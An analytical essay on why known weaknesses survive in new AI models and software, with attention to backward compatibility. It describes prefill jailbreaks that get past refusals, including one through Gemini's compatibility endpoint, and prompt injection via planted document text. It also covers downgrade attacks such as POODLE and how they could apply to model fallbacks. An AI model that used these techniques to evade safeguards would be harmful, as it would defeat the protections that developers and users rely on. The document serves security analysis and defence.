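# Backward compatibility and the survival of known vulnerabilities in new AI models

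## How an old weakness can survive in a new model

Attackers can get past a language model's refusals by writing the first words of its answer themselves. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that, in tests on Google's model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Google's own interface no longer accepted requests containing such an opening. A second Google address, which takes requests in the format of the competing company OpenAI, still accepted them. The researchers told the affected companies about the weakness on 20 May 2026.

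Gemini is a large language model, a program that continues a text and that its developer has trained to answer questions, write code and refuse certain requests. Other firms build applications on such models, using prompts, code and descriptions of software tools that were written for and tested on one particular model. Eventually the developer replaces that model with a new *model generation*. A *snapshot* is a dated version that the developer keeps fixed. Customers want their applications to keep working after the change, so they want *backward compatibility*, which means that code and prompts written for an older version still work on a newer one.

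That property could also preserve weaknesses, because if honest customers and attackers send the same kind of input, a developer may be unable to block the attackers without breaking the customers' applications. But a weakness can persist in a new model for several other reasons, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens when an application calls a model.

### What a caller sends

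An application that answers questions about trains, for example, begins its request to the model with a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, such as to discuss only rail travel and reply in English. The conversation's messages follow, including earlier turns, each labeled with its speaker. The request may also contain tool definitions, which describe functions the model can use, such as a timetable lookup. In *tool calling*, the convention for using these functions, the model outputs a structured request for the lookup, outside software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own".

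The application normally sends all of this again at every turn, so the transcript grows with the conversation. Brůna and colleagues explain that the networks behind these models have no memory between requests, and each new piece of output depends only on the text supplied and the output so far. The caller therefore controls the model's record of earlier turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explicitly allows developers to include earlier "assistant" turns that Claude never wrote. Anthropic now offers a beta alternative in which its servers store the conversation and the caller sends only what is new, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.

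Before the request reaches the model, software flattens it into one sequence of text using a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that identify which text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Tool definitions go into this text too. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software builds a single system prompt from them and the developer's instructions. Templates differ between models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, compares two models that share a base but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. The final marker usually opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

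So the request's separate fields become one text with markers between them. The model has to learn in training to give the developer's words more weight than a stranger's, because nothing in the text forces it to, and it learns this imperfectly. A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. *Prompt injection* is untrusted text that a model treats as instructions from someone entitled to give them, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that the user wanted summarised. An attacker may use prompt injection to achieve a jailbreak, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists data theft and the misuse of tools among the uses of prompt injection.

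The format in the Gemini case is called *prefill*, which is text the caller supplies as the beginning of the model's own answer. The software leaves off the marker that would end the model's turn, so the model continues from that text. Many people use prefill for ordinary purposes. For example, a developer who needs output in a strict data format can supply the format's opening characters, which makes the model much more likely to stay in that format.

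### Three places where a weakness can sit

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language-model system into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and argue that its risks come from the whole stack, not just the model. An analysis of compatibility needs a coarser division, based on who can repair a weakness.

The first place an old weakness can survive is in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model continues a text. Only more training changes them. Brůna and colleagues trace the prefill problem to the weights. They argue that the model treats everything earlier in the sequence as authoritative, including words it supposedly wrote itself, and that only retraining can remove this property.

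The *serving layer* is the software between the caller and the weights that formats, checks and filters requests. Whoever runs the model can change this layer without any training, and can run several versions of it side by side. This is how the Gemini gap arose. A *compatibility endpoint* is an address at which one company's models accept requests written in another company's format. With Google's *OpenAI compatibility* service, still in beta, a developer changes three lines of code to reach Gemini through OpenAI's libraries. Gemini's own address rejected prefill, but the compatibility endpoint accepted it for the same model. The gap may since have closed. According to documentation from the vendor Evolink, Gemini models from 3.5 onward also reject such requests in OpenAI's format, though this is thin evidence.

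A model can resist prefill attacks even when its serving layer accepts prefill. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both accepted prefill when Brůna and colleagues tested them, but the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 99% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A developer can fix this weakness in the serving layer or in the model, or leave it unfixed in both.

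The third place an old weakness can survive is in everything around the model, including customers' applications, shared protocols, file formats, and the libraries that load models from disk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A weakness may therefore exist only in the combination of a model and its surroundings. Repairs here are slow because no single company controls all the parts. The pressure to stay compatible is also easiest to see here. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how model files in older formats bypassed newer security checks in Keras and scikit-learn, two widely used machine-learning libraries, and could run an attacker's code even under settings that users believed were secure. The Keras team extended the new protections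 to the old format. The fix in Skops, a tool for sharing scikit-learn models, warns users of the risk and asks for their explicit confirmation. Both teams reduced the danger without abolishing the old format, and compatibility is no reason to avoid a repair that lets legitimate users keep working as before.

Companies promise different amounts of stability in these places. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI commits to avoiding breaking changes to its interface, client libraries and model families "whenever reasonably possible". But it warns that models' responses to prompts may change between snapshots, and advises customers to pin a fixed version and run their own tests. Compatibility will therefore probably preserve weaknesses in the serving layer and in shared formats more often than in the weights. Developers have a commercial reason to keep a new model's behaviour similar, since customers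 complain when it breaks their prompts, but no one has promised that it won't.

### The compatibility explanation and its rivals

A way of responding to input is *known-vulnerable behaviour* if someone has publicly shown, or reported to the developer, that attackers can exploit it. The *compatibility explanation* is the claim that such a weakness survives because removing it would break legitimate existing uses. This seems plausible because companies do keep old features for existing customers, and sometimes say so. Google's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, for example, lists a deprecated message type that remains available "for backwards compatibility". Nothing in that entry suggests a security problem, so it shows that the motive exists but not that it causes vulnerabilities to survive.

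A weakness might also survive because the new model is partly the old one. A developer can train an existing base model further and release the result under a new name, or train a new base model on much the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that small models built from one pretraining run (the long first phase of training on general text) were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. On this account, the weakness carries over with the weights without anyone deciding to keep it, and a sufficiently fresh start might remove it.

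A weakness may also survive because no developer knows how to remove it. A model that reads instructions and data in one sequence can confuse the two, and if nobody can train that confusion away, every generation will have it, including the first model from a company with no existing customers to protect. Unlike the other explanations, this one can be refuted by a single counterexample. Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to prefill attacks shows that at least one developer can train a model to withstand them, although its competitors may not know the method.

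A weakness may also survive because fixing it is expensive or makes the model less useful. Filters that screen every request add expense, and attackers can target the filters themselves, as Brůna and colleagues note. Stricter safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions. Of the rival explanations, this one is closest to the compatibility explanation and easily confused with it, because in both cases the fix would hurt honest users. But a model that is slower or refuses too much is worse for new customers as well, whereas a change of format hurts only customers who have old code to rewrite.

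Finally, the developer may not regard the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic's guide presents prefill as an ordinary way to shape a response, and gives an example in which it produces a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. A company that considers the behaviour a useful feature, and treats misuse as a separate problem, would see no need to fix it.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same weakness. A reasonably good way to separate them is to ask whether a developer with no existing customers would have shipped the same behaviour. If so, one of the other explanations is enough, and if not, compatibility is part of the cause. Companies occasionally run something close to this experiment through *grandfathering*, which means exempting existing customers from a new restriction. A company that imposes a security fix on new accounts but spares the old ones clearly knows how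 to make the fix and can bear its running costs, so the remaining explanation for the exemption is compatibility with the old accounts.

Measurement alone may not explain why a weakness survived. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. To compare an old model with its replacement, they can compute a *carry-over rate*, the share of attacks successful against one model that also work on another. A high carry-over rate establishes that a weakness persisted, but it is consistent with every explanation above. The harm that updates do to customers can be measured in *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Many negative flips would show that updates harm customers, but not that this harm stopped anyone from fixing a security hole.

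### A four-part test

A case supports the compatibility explanation if it meets four conditions.

1. The behaviour was known to be exploitable. Someone had demonstrated it in public or reported it to the developer, and early enough to affect the new model.
2. A fix existed. Another model resisted the attack, another interface of the same company blocked it, or a defence had worked in tests on a comparable system.
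3. The fix would break legitimate uses. It should be possible to name them, as Google does in its migration guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash, where it tells developers who used prefill to suppress introductory remarks or force a data format what to use instead.
4. The developer withheld, delayed or narrowed the fix for that reason.

The third condition does not imply the fourth. Google ended prefill even though doing so could break customers' code. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, for a model released on 21 July 2026, lists the change among "potentially breaking changes".

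The fourth condition is also the hardest to establish, because the people who know the company's reason mostly work there. Release notes, a migration guide or a reply to the person who reported the flaw can provide evidence of the reason, but an outsider's inference is not enough, however sensible. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* concludes that backward compatibility "often takes precedence", which may well be right but is the researchers' judgement about other people's priorities. This test will miss real cases, since companies seldom explain why they have not fixed something, so a case that fails only for lack of a stated reason is unproven rather than refuted. The test can also accept false cases, because "our customers depend on it" is a more presentable reason than "we hadn't got round to it". Even an explicit statement is therefore worth checking against what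 the company did.

In an invented example, a company's request format puts the user's question and the document to be summarised in one field. Researchers report that the model can follow a sentence planted in the document as if it were the user's instruction. The company builds a second format with separate fields and trains its next model to use it, and in trials the attack almost never works. But several thousand customers have code that fills the single field. On release day the company announces that new accounts must use the separate fields, while existing accounts may keep the old format for eighteen months so that their applications go on working. The new model therefore still has the old weakness for existing customers who keep the old format.

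In a variation on this case, everything is the same up to release day, but the company then ships the new model with only the single field, for all accounts, and gives no explanation. Eighteen months later it introduces the separate fields. The engineer in charge recalls that they had slowed answers on long documents by a third, and that the team had waited until it could fix the slowdown. Thousands of applications would have broken here too, so the first three conditions hold. The fourth fails because the company waited for reasons of speed. An observer who knew only about the weakness, the fix and the customers would have guessed the wrong reason.

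## What software history shows about compatibility and old vulnerabilities

For decades, software companies have weighed fixing old security holes against keeping their products compatible with what existing customers use, and the records are much better than anything AI companies have published. These records are case histories that people remember because something went wrong, so they can show how compatibility keeps a vulnerability from being removed, but not how often this happens.

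### How a downgrade attack works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two programs first agree on how to encrypt what follows. They once used a protocol called SSL, and later its successor, TLS. By 2014 TLS had replaced SSL for most practical purposes, but Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) noted that nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, which was almost 18 years old. The full advisory, *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), showed how to exploit that support to attack people whose browser and bank both supported TLS.

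A *downgrade attack* pushes two parties into using an older, weaker version than the best one they share. POODLE did it in four steps.

1. The browser offers the newest version of TLS it knows. If nobody interferes, the server picks the latest version that both support, and the protocol protects that choice against tampering.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, makes the connection fail.
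3. The browser cannot tell sabotage from a faulty server. Some servers mishandled offers of newer versions, so browser makers had programmed their browsers to try again with older ones, down to SSL 3.0.
4. The attacker lets the SSL 3.0 attempt through, and the old flaw applies. SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in fixed-size blocks and fill the last block with padding, but its integrity check does not cover the padding. The attacker replaces the padding with a copy of an encrypted block that contains part of a login cookie. The server usually rejects the altered message. About once in 256 attempts it accepts, and the acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie.

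A script on another web page can make the victim's browser send the necessary requests. At 256 requests per byte, stealing a sixteen-byte cookie would take about 4,000 requests, and an attacker with the cookie can usually act as the logged-in user. The version negotiation in the first step was sound, but the retry, which browser makers had added only to cope with other people's faulty servers, made the attack possible.

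Turning off SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops the attack completely. Möller and colleagues accepted that this might not be immediately practical for people who occasionally needed SSL 3.0 to reach legacy systems, so they also recommended that the browser attach a signal to any retry with an older version. A server that recognizes the signal and supports a newer version refuses the connection, because without interference the browser would not have needed to retry. A server that supports nothing newer connects as before. This protects people only after both the browser and the server have been updated, but it causes ordinary users almost no disruption.

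### When the old option endangers users of the new one

Users could avoid POODLE by switching off SSL 3.0 in their browsers. *One Bad Apple* (Jager, Paterson and Somorovsky, 2013) describes a case where users could not protect themselves this way. It concerns XML Encryption, a standard that banks, governments and health services use to encrypt structured documents. Jager and Somorovsky had already broken CBC, one of the standard's encryption methods. The standards body responded by adding a stronger method, GCM, but kept CBC for backward compatibility. Every program that followed the standard had to support both methods, and the same key worked for both.

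Each message carries a label naming its encryption method, and an attacker can change the label. An attacker who intercepts a message encrypted with GCM can guess what one block contains, use the guess to build a short fake message, label it CBC and send it to the receiver. The receiver decrypts the fake into well-formed text if the guess is right, but almost always returns an error if it is wrong, since a random fake passes only about 0.6% of the time. Because the receiver still supports CBC, the attacker can check guesses about GCM messages even if every honest sender has stopped using CBC.

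In tests on two software libraries, Jager and colleagues needed about 37 queries to recover one unknown letter or digit in a block they otherwise knew. Two unknown characters took roughly 2,100 queries and three took 143,000, so in its basic form the attack suits text the attacker mostly knows already. The researchers tested only the libraries, not the applications built on them, which might have had their own defences.

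Separate keys for the two methods would have stopped this attack without removing either method. Dropping CBC would have worked too, but it would have cut off everyone whose software supported nothing else. Almost a year after the original attack on CBC became public, users of some major frameworks still could not adopt GCM because the underlying platforms did not support it. Removing a method from a standard does not remove it from programs. One of the two libraries still accepted a form of CBC that the draft standard it nominally followed had already dropped.

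### Two removals that Microsoft delayed

Windows computers share files and printers through a protocol called SMB, whose first version, SMBv1, dates from the 1980s. Windows itself had not depended on SMBv1 since 2006, according to RunAs Radio's *Turn Off SMB1 with Ned Pyle*, an interview with the Microsoft manager responsible for the protocol. From Windows 8.1 onward, administrators could easily remove SMBv1, but most never did, and Windows kept including it by default.

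Pyle (2015) publicly argued that the protocol was "better off dead". In *Stop using SMB1*, Pyle (2016) warned that an attacker could block the newer versions and force a computer back to SMBv1, which lacked their protections, and wrote that Microsoft had seen this happen. POODLE relied on the same kind of downgrade. The post also listed the people who still had a legitimate need for SMBv1: those running Windows XP or Server 2003 under special support contracts, those with old management software, and those with office printers that could save scans to a shared folder only through SMBv1. On the same day, in *The not future of SMB1*, Pyle (2016) asked customers whether Microsoft should remove the protocol by default and invited those who objected to explain why.

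Windows still included SMBv1 in May 2017, when WannaCry, a ransomware program that locks files and demands payment, spread around the world. *Retire Those Old Legacy Protocols* (Bergson, 2018) describes how it infected one machine in an organisation and then copied itself to others through a flaw in SMBv1. Petya, a second attack, also used SMBv1 about a month later. On 30 June 2017, Pyle announced that the autumn releases of Windows 10 and Windows Server would leave SMBv1 out by default in most cases. Microsoft had already planned to retire the protocol, but WannaCry sped up its removal, according to RunAs Radio.

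Compatibility contributed to WannaCry indirectly, by keeping old code running on millions of computers that didn't need it, so that a newly discovered flaw could reach all of them. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, two months before the attack, and the patch left the SMB1 protocol working. WannaCry spread among machines that had not received the patch. According to Microsoft's *SMB1*, customers who had installed the patch but still allowed the protocol remained at high risk.

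The downgrade weakness is a better match for the four-part test. Microsoft knew of it by 2016, newer versions of SMB had the missing protections, and removing the old version would have broken some people's printers. The evidence for the fourth condition is good but not perfect. The survey shows that Microsoft weighed customers' objections before it changed the default, and RunAs Radio describes other companies' devices and software as the remaining challenge, but in neither does Microsoft quite say that it delayed removal for customers' sake. Even after the default changed, a Microsoft post was still begging customers to get rid of systems that could use nothing newer.

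Microsoft's motive is clearer in a dispute over Office macros, which are small programs inside documents. Businesses use macros to automate spreadsheets, and criminals use them to run malware on the computers of people who open emailed files. Office used to show a warning with a button that let the user run the macro anyway. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and three other programs would block macros in files from the internet without offering that button. It began the rollout in April. In early July it withdrew the block, citing user feedback, and soon added that the withdrawal was temporary while it made the change easier to use. It resumed the rollout about two weeks later, with clearer instructions for users and administrators.

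All four conditions hold here. The danger was well known, the fix had already shipped, it interfered with honest people's work, and Microsoft withdrew it because those people complained. But the case also shows that such a delay can be short. The complaints delayed the fix by about two weeks, and Microsoft addressed them mostly with better documentation.

### How many flaws new versions inherit

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, counted inherited vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They studied fifteen versions, the first from May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities that people identified over the next seven and a half years. They then searched the old source code by hand to find when each one had entered. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. Half of those 87 stayed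 undiscovered for more than two and a half years.

This is strong evidence that weaknesses survive from version to version, but it does little to support the compatibility explanation. At least 61% of the lines of code in the last version had not changed since the first, so the old code's 62% share of the flaws was roughly proportional to its size. Ozment and Schechter considered whether the old code was worse, and concluded that there was just more of it. The true share of old flaws may be somewhat lower, because they chose the earliest possible date whenever they were unsure when a flaw had entered. People had also had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

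Later work by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, covers far more software. They started from 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. For 1,171 of these, they had reliable records of the change that introduced the flaw. They estimated the date for the others from the age of the code changed by the fix, after checking this method against the reliable records. The average vulnerability stayed in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

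Vulnerability lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve, except for the very oldest flaws. The share of vulnerabilities still in the code after *t* days is roughly *e* to the power of −*t*/1501. Half are gone after about 1,040 days, but around 9% last ten years. These figures cover only flaws that someone eventually found and fixed. The average age at repair was also rising, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not think this was a good sign, as it would be if developers were clearing a backlog of very old flaws while adding few new ones. In that case the curve would have changed shape, but it had only stretched.

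In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. As in the earlier study, each release inherited most of its vulnerabilities from the one before. But for most of them, the patch came out at the same time as the public disclosure. Some developers will have known earlier, since researchers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Even so, most of these flaws seem to have survived because nobody had noticed them, so they fail the first condition of the test.

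Most of these vulnerabilities were also of a kind that developers can usually fix without breaking compatibility. A typical one is a programming mistake that lets an attacker write outside the memory set aside for some data. Legitimate programs seldom rely on such a mistake. SSL 3.0's flawed padding, however, was part of the protocol's design, so any program that used SSL 3.0 had to pad data that way. Compatibility mostly preserves design flaws like this one, and the studies of OpenBSD and Firefox do not count them separately.

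Inherited code can get safer with age if people keep repairing it. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, reports of the oldest flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second. Shi and colleagues found that vulnerabilities per line fell in almost every release over 22 years, although new code was not reliably better than old code.

### Why people come to depend on mistakes

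*Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. A programmer might write code that relies on the exact wording of an error message, or on a list arriving in a certain order, without knowing that either could change. Under this law, any change to how such a system behaves, including a security fix, will affect somebody.

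A much older rule of internet engineering, the *robustness principle*, may make the problem worse. It advises programmers to be strict about what their software sends and tolerant about what it accepts. An early version appears in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, which was written in the expectation that people would interpret it differently. Tolerance let imperfect programs work together, and many engineers credit it with much of the internet's success. The browsers' retry in POODLE was a similar kind of tolerance, meant to accommodate servers that implemented the protocol incorrectly.

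In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document from the committee that oversees the internet's architecture, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against applying the principle too widely. If existing programs reject a mistake, the developer of a new program who makes it finds out at once and has to correct it. If existing programs accept the mistake, the developer never learns of it, and every later program has to accept it too. Eventually a new program must copy old errors to work at all. For example, some widely used servers had a bug that made them drop the connection if a browser's opening TLS message ended with an empty field, and browser makers had to arrange their messages to avoid it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that engineers keep correcting both the specification and the software, and that they sometimes exclude programs that will not change. They name SSL 3.0 as an obsolete mechanism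 that it can be desirable to force out.

The document received "broad but not unanimous approval" from the committee because some engineers doubted that its advice applied in every situation. Thomson and Schinazi limit the advice to software that people can update, and some equipment never gets an update. They also concede that exclusion can split a protocol into incompatible versions, which may do more harm than the original mistake. Their argument is strongest where someone can update most of the software in use fairly quickly.

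### How the web retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1

TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had been in use since 1999 and 2006, yet browser makers removed them with little disruption, partly because the replacement was already in place. According to Bergson's guide, Windows had used TLS 1.2 by default since Windows 8. Bergson also advises administrators to find out which machines still use old protocols before turning anything off, and warns that some remote connections to Windows 7 will fail without a particular update. Businesses had a reason to do this tedious work because the payment-card industry's security board required them to disable TLS 1.0 by 30 June 2018.

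In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Google reported that about 0.5% of Chrome's secure connections still used them. Acting together probably mattered as much as the low number. If only one browser had stopped opening an old website, its users could have switched to another, but when all the main browsers blocked it, the website's owner had to upgrade.

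Compatibility delayed even this removal. Mozilla turned the old versions off in March 2020, then turned them back on so people could reach government websites with information about Covid-19. It turned them off again that summer. The body that publishes internet standards formally deprecated both versions in March 2021.

SMBv1 was much harder to retire, although its replacement was just as old. Browsers update themselves every few weeks and a website's owner can upgrade a server in an afternoon, but an office printer may run the same software until someone throws it away, and Microsoft could not change that software.

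### What carries over to AI models

Request formats and other features of the serving layer are ordinary software, so much of this history applies to them directly. A company can delete such a feature completely and use a simple test to confirm that no code still accepts the old format, provided it has found every place that does. Google's compatibility endpoint kept accepting prefill after Google's own interface had stopped, which is the same sort of oversight or choice as a library still supporting a method that its standard has dropped.

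Removing an old format should be easier for AI companies than removing SMBv1 was for Microsoft, which had to wait for forgotten printers that still used it. A company that runs its own model can see which customers use the old format, write to them, and switch it off for everyone on the same day. It can also choose to let existing customers keep the format while closing it to new ones. A company has less control over openly released weights, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it indefinitely.

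Downgrade attacks also apply to AI models. Some applications could send requests to an older model whenever the newer one fails or is too busy. An attacker who can cause the failure can choose which model answers, so the newer model's better training doesn't help. *One Bad Apple* points to a problem that may be even more awkward. If a company trains a model to obey a new, safer way of marking instructions but also to keep obeying the old way, an attacker can use the old way against an application that has switched to the new one, even though the application's developer did everything right.

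The comparison with software does not hold for learned behaviour. Engineers could remove SSL 3.0 from a browser without changing the rest because its rules were in known files. A model's tendency to follow a planted instruction comes from the same weights that produce everything else it does. Further training can make the tendency rarer, but usually cannot remove it exactly, and may disturb other behaviour that customers rely on. Tests afterwards can show that the known attacks fail, but not that every variation will.

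Hyrum's law probably also applies more strongly to models than to protocols. Engineers can at least argue about whether a behaviour was ever part of a protocol's specification, but nobody has written a complete specification of how a model responds to prompts, so customers build almost entirely on behaviour they have observed. Nor can anyone compare two sets of weights the way the OpenBSD researchers compared two versions line by line to see what the new one had inherited. A block in the serving layer can be as exact as any protocol change, but the weakness stays in the weights, and anyone who finds another way to reach it can still exploit it.

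## How often model updates break existing applications

Hyrum's law predicts that customers will build on behaviour that nobody promised them. If they do, a new model should break some of their applications even when it is better overall. Researchers have tested this by giving an old model and its replacement the same prompts and comparing the answers case by case.

### Counting what an update breaks

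The *negative flip rate* is the number of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, divided by all cases. Suppose a company tests two models on sorting 1,000 customer emails by department. The old model sorts 800 correctly. The new one correctly sorts 90 that the old one got wrong, but missorts 40 that the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and the negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

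The accuracy figures don't show the company those 40 emails, which may cause more trouble than the 90 new successes prevent. Its staff may have learned which emails the old model got wrong and started checking them by hand, but nobody is checking the ones it got right.

Some researchers instead divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which here gives 40/800, or 5%. The two rates differ more when the old model was often wrong.

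### Evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports a 2023 comparison of five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released over 18 months. Each model labelled online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers wrote four prompts, ranging from a bare instruction to one with two worked examples, and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the prompt-and-model combinations, usually by more than five percentage points. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

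The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. OpenAI made one of these updates silently, by changing the model behind a general name that many developers used. On the online comments, accuracy fell 9.6 points with the bare instruction but rose about four points with the prompt that included examples. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the software dataset but 90% of its flips, so the main effect on a moderation tool would have been to miss abuse that it used to catch.

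These figures may overstate what developers experienced. Six of the ten model pairs skipped at least one version, and nobody adapted the prompts to the newer model, which a careful developer would have done. Accuracy is also a crude measure for the online comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that labeled every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models.

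Applications may break partly because of what developers leave out of their prompts. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so a developer could easily come to rely on such behaviour without noticing.

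Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's open model Llama 3. Most results stayed stable or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When the prompt left a requirement out, the model's success at meeting it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. Developers can't fully solve this by stating every requirement in the prompt, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

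A security fix could break applications in the same way, because few prompts specify how a model should treat instructions inside a pasted document, so applications depend on the model's default behavior.

### Evidence from 2026

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of small open models released between December 2023 and April 2025. In one test, on 3,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. But the new model got 365 questions wrong that the old one had got right, and about 428 right that the old one had got wrong. Sheng and Lu report a flip rate of 29.3%, which is the 365 newly wrong answers as a share of the 1,245 questions the old model got right. As a share of all 3,000 questions, the rate is 12.2%.

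Many of those flips were probably guesses that happened to come out differently. Qwen2.5 got fewer than half the questions right, and on multiple-choice tests the flips were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. It did much better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, solving 1,196, of which Qwen3 failed 31. Developers usually build applications on tasks that a model already does well, so the maths result may be closer to their experience. On two sets of coding tasks, however, the newer models failed between 10% and 25% of the tasks that the older ones had solved, although no comparison involved more than 40 flips.

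*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers more recent commercial models. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as right only if it exactly matched a human's. One prompt asked for a grade more or less directly, while the other made the model score the passage against a list of questions first.

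When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the direct prompt, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements became wrong, but that figure must be a share of all judgements. Losing 28% of the correct ones would have lowered accuracy by at most about 17 points, and it fell by more than 20. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct judgements wrong.

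The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash caused far less disruption, with a flip rate of 2.3%. Some of those flips may be due to chance, because individual judgements could have varied between repeated runs of the Gemini models even though the overall scores were almost the same.

The table gives flip rates as shares of all cases. The rates for MMLU-Pro come from dividing the number of flips by 3,000.

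| Update | Task | Change in accuracy, in points | Negative flip rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance, direct prompt | −20.2 and −21.6 | 28.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance, list of questions | +6.1 and +1.0 | 11.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Relevance, direct prompt | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% | Yu and colleagues |
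| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12.2% | Sheng and Lu |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 9.2% | Sheng and Lu |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 7.2% | Sheng and Lu |

Even the update to Gemma 2, which raised accuracy by 14 points, broke about one answer in fourteen. Developers have to test their own applications to know how an update will affect them. Yu and colleagues recommend rechecking prompts against human judgements after every update, which means automatic grading saves less labour than intended.

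Most of the flips examined had nothing to do with format. A model classified the failures in the Gemini Flash family, and a sample of 50 was checked by hand. Under the direct prompt, only 4.6% of the failures came from badly formatted output. In 31.3%, the newer model gave too much weight to one detail, and in 13.9% it applied the criteria too strictly.

### What companies promise to keep stable

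OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise more about the format of requests than about how their models respond. Even OpenAI's commitment to a stable interface allows changes to the order of a response's fields or the length of an identifier, which OpenAI classes as backward-compatible. An application that relies on either could fail after such a change.

According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the company preserves existing input and output parameters within each version of its interface. It tells developers who follow the documentation that it generally "will not break your usage", but makes no such commitment about Claude's answers. The October 2026 version, the first new one since June 2023, removed three settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. A new model can also break old requests without a new API version. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and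 4.8 return an error if a caller changes those settings from their defaults.

Customers who choose a stable model may not keep it for long. In July 2026, Google told developers that "stable models usually don't change" and recommended them for most finished applications. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced eight weeks later that requests for it would automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the flip rate in the relevance study applied to a customer making 10,000 such judgements, about 230 correct ones would become wrong with no change to the customer's code. On Google's cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically return an error instead, according to Google's *model versions*, which breaks the application completely but makes the problem visible to the customer.

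Developers can pin a snapshot, but this only postpones the problem until the provider removes that snapshot. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice before removing several older image models.

Companies also treat existing customers differently from new ones. As of August 2025, the policy in Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* let existing users keep using a deprecated model until its retirement but closed it to new users. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already been using them. It said it needed enough capacity for both old and new applications and would keep serving the models until further notice.

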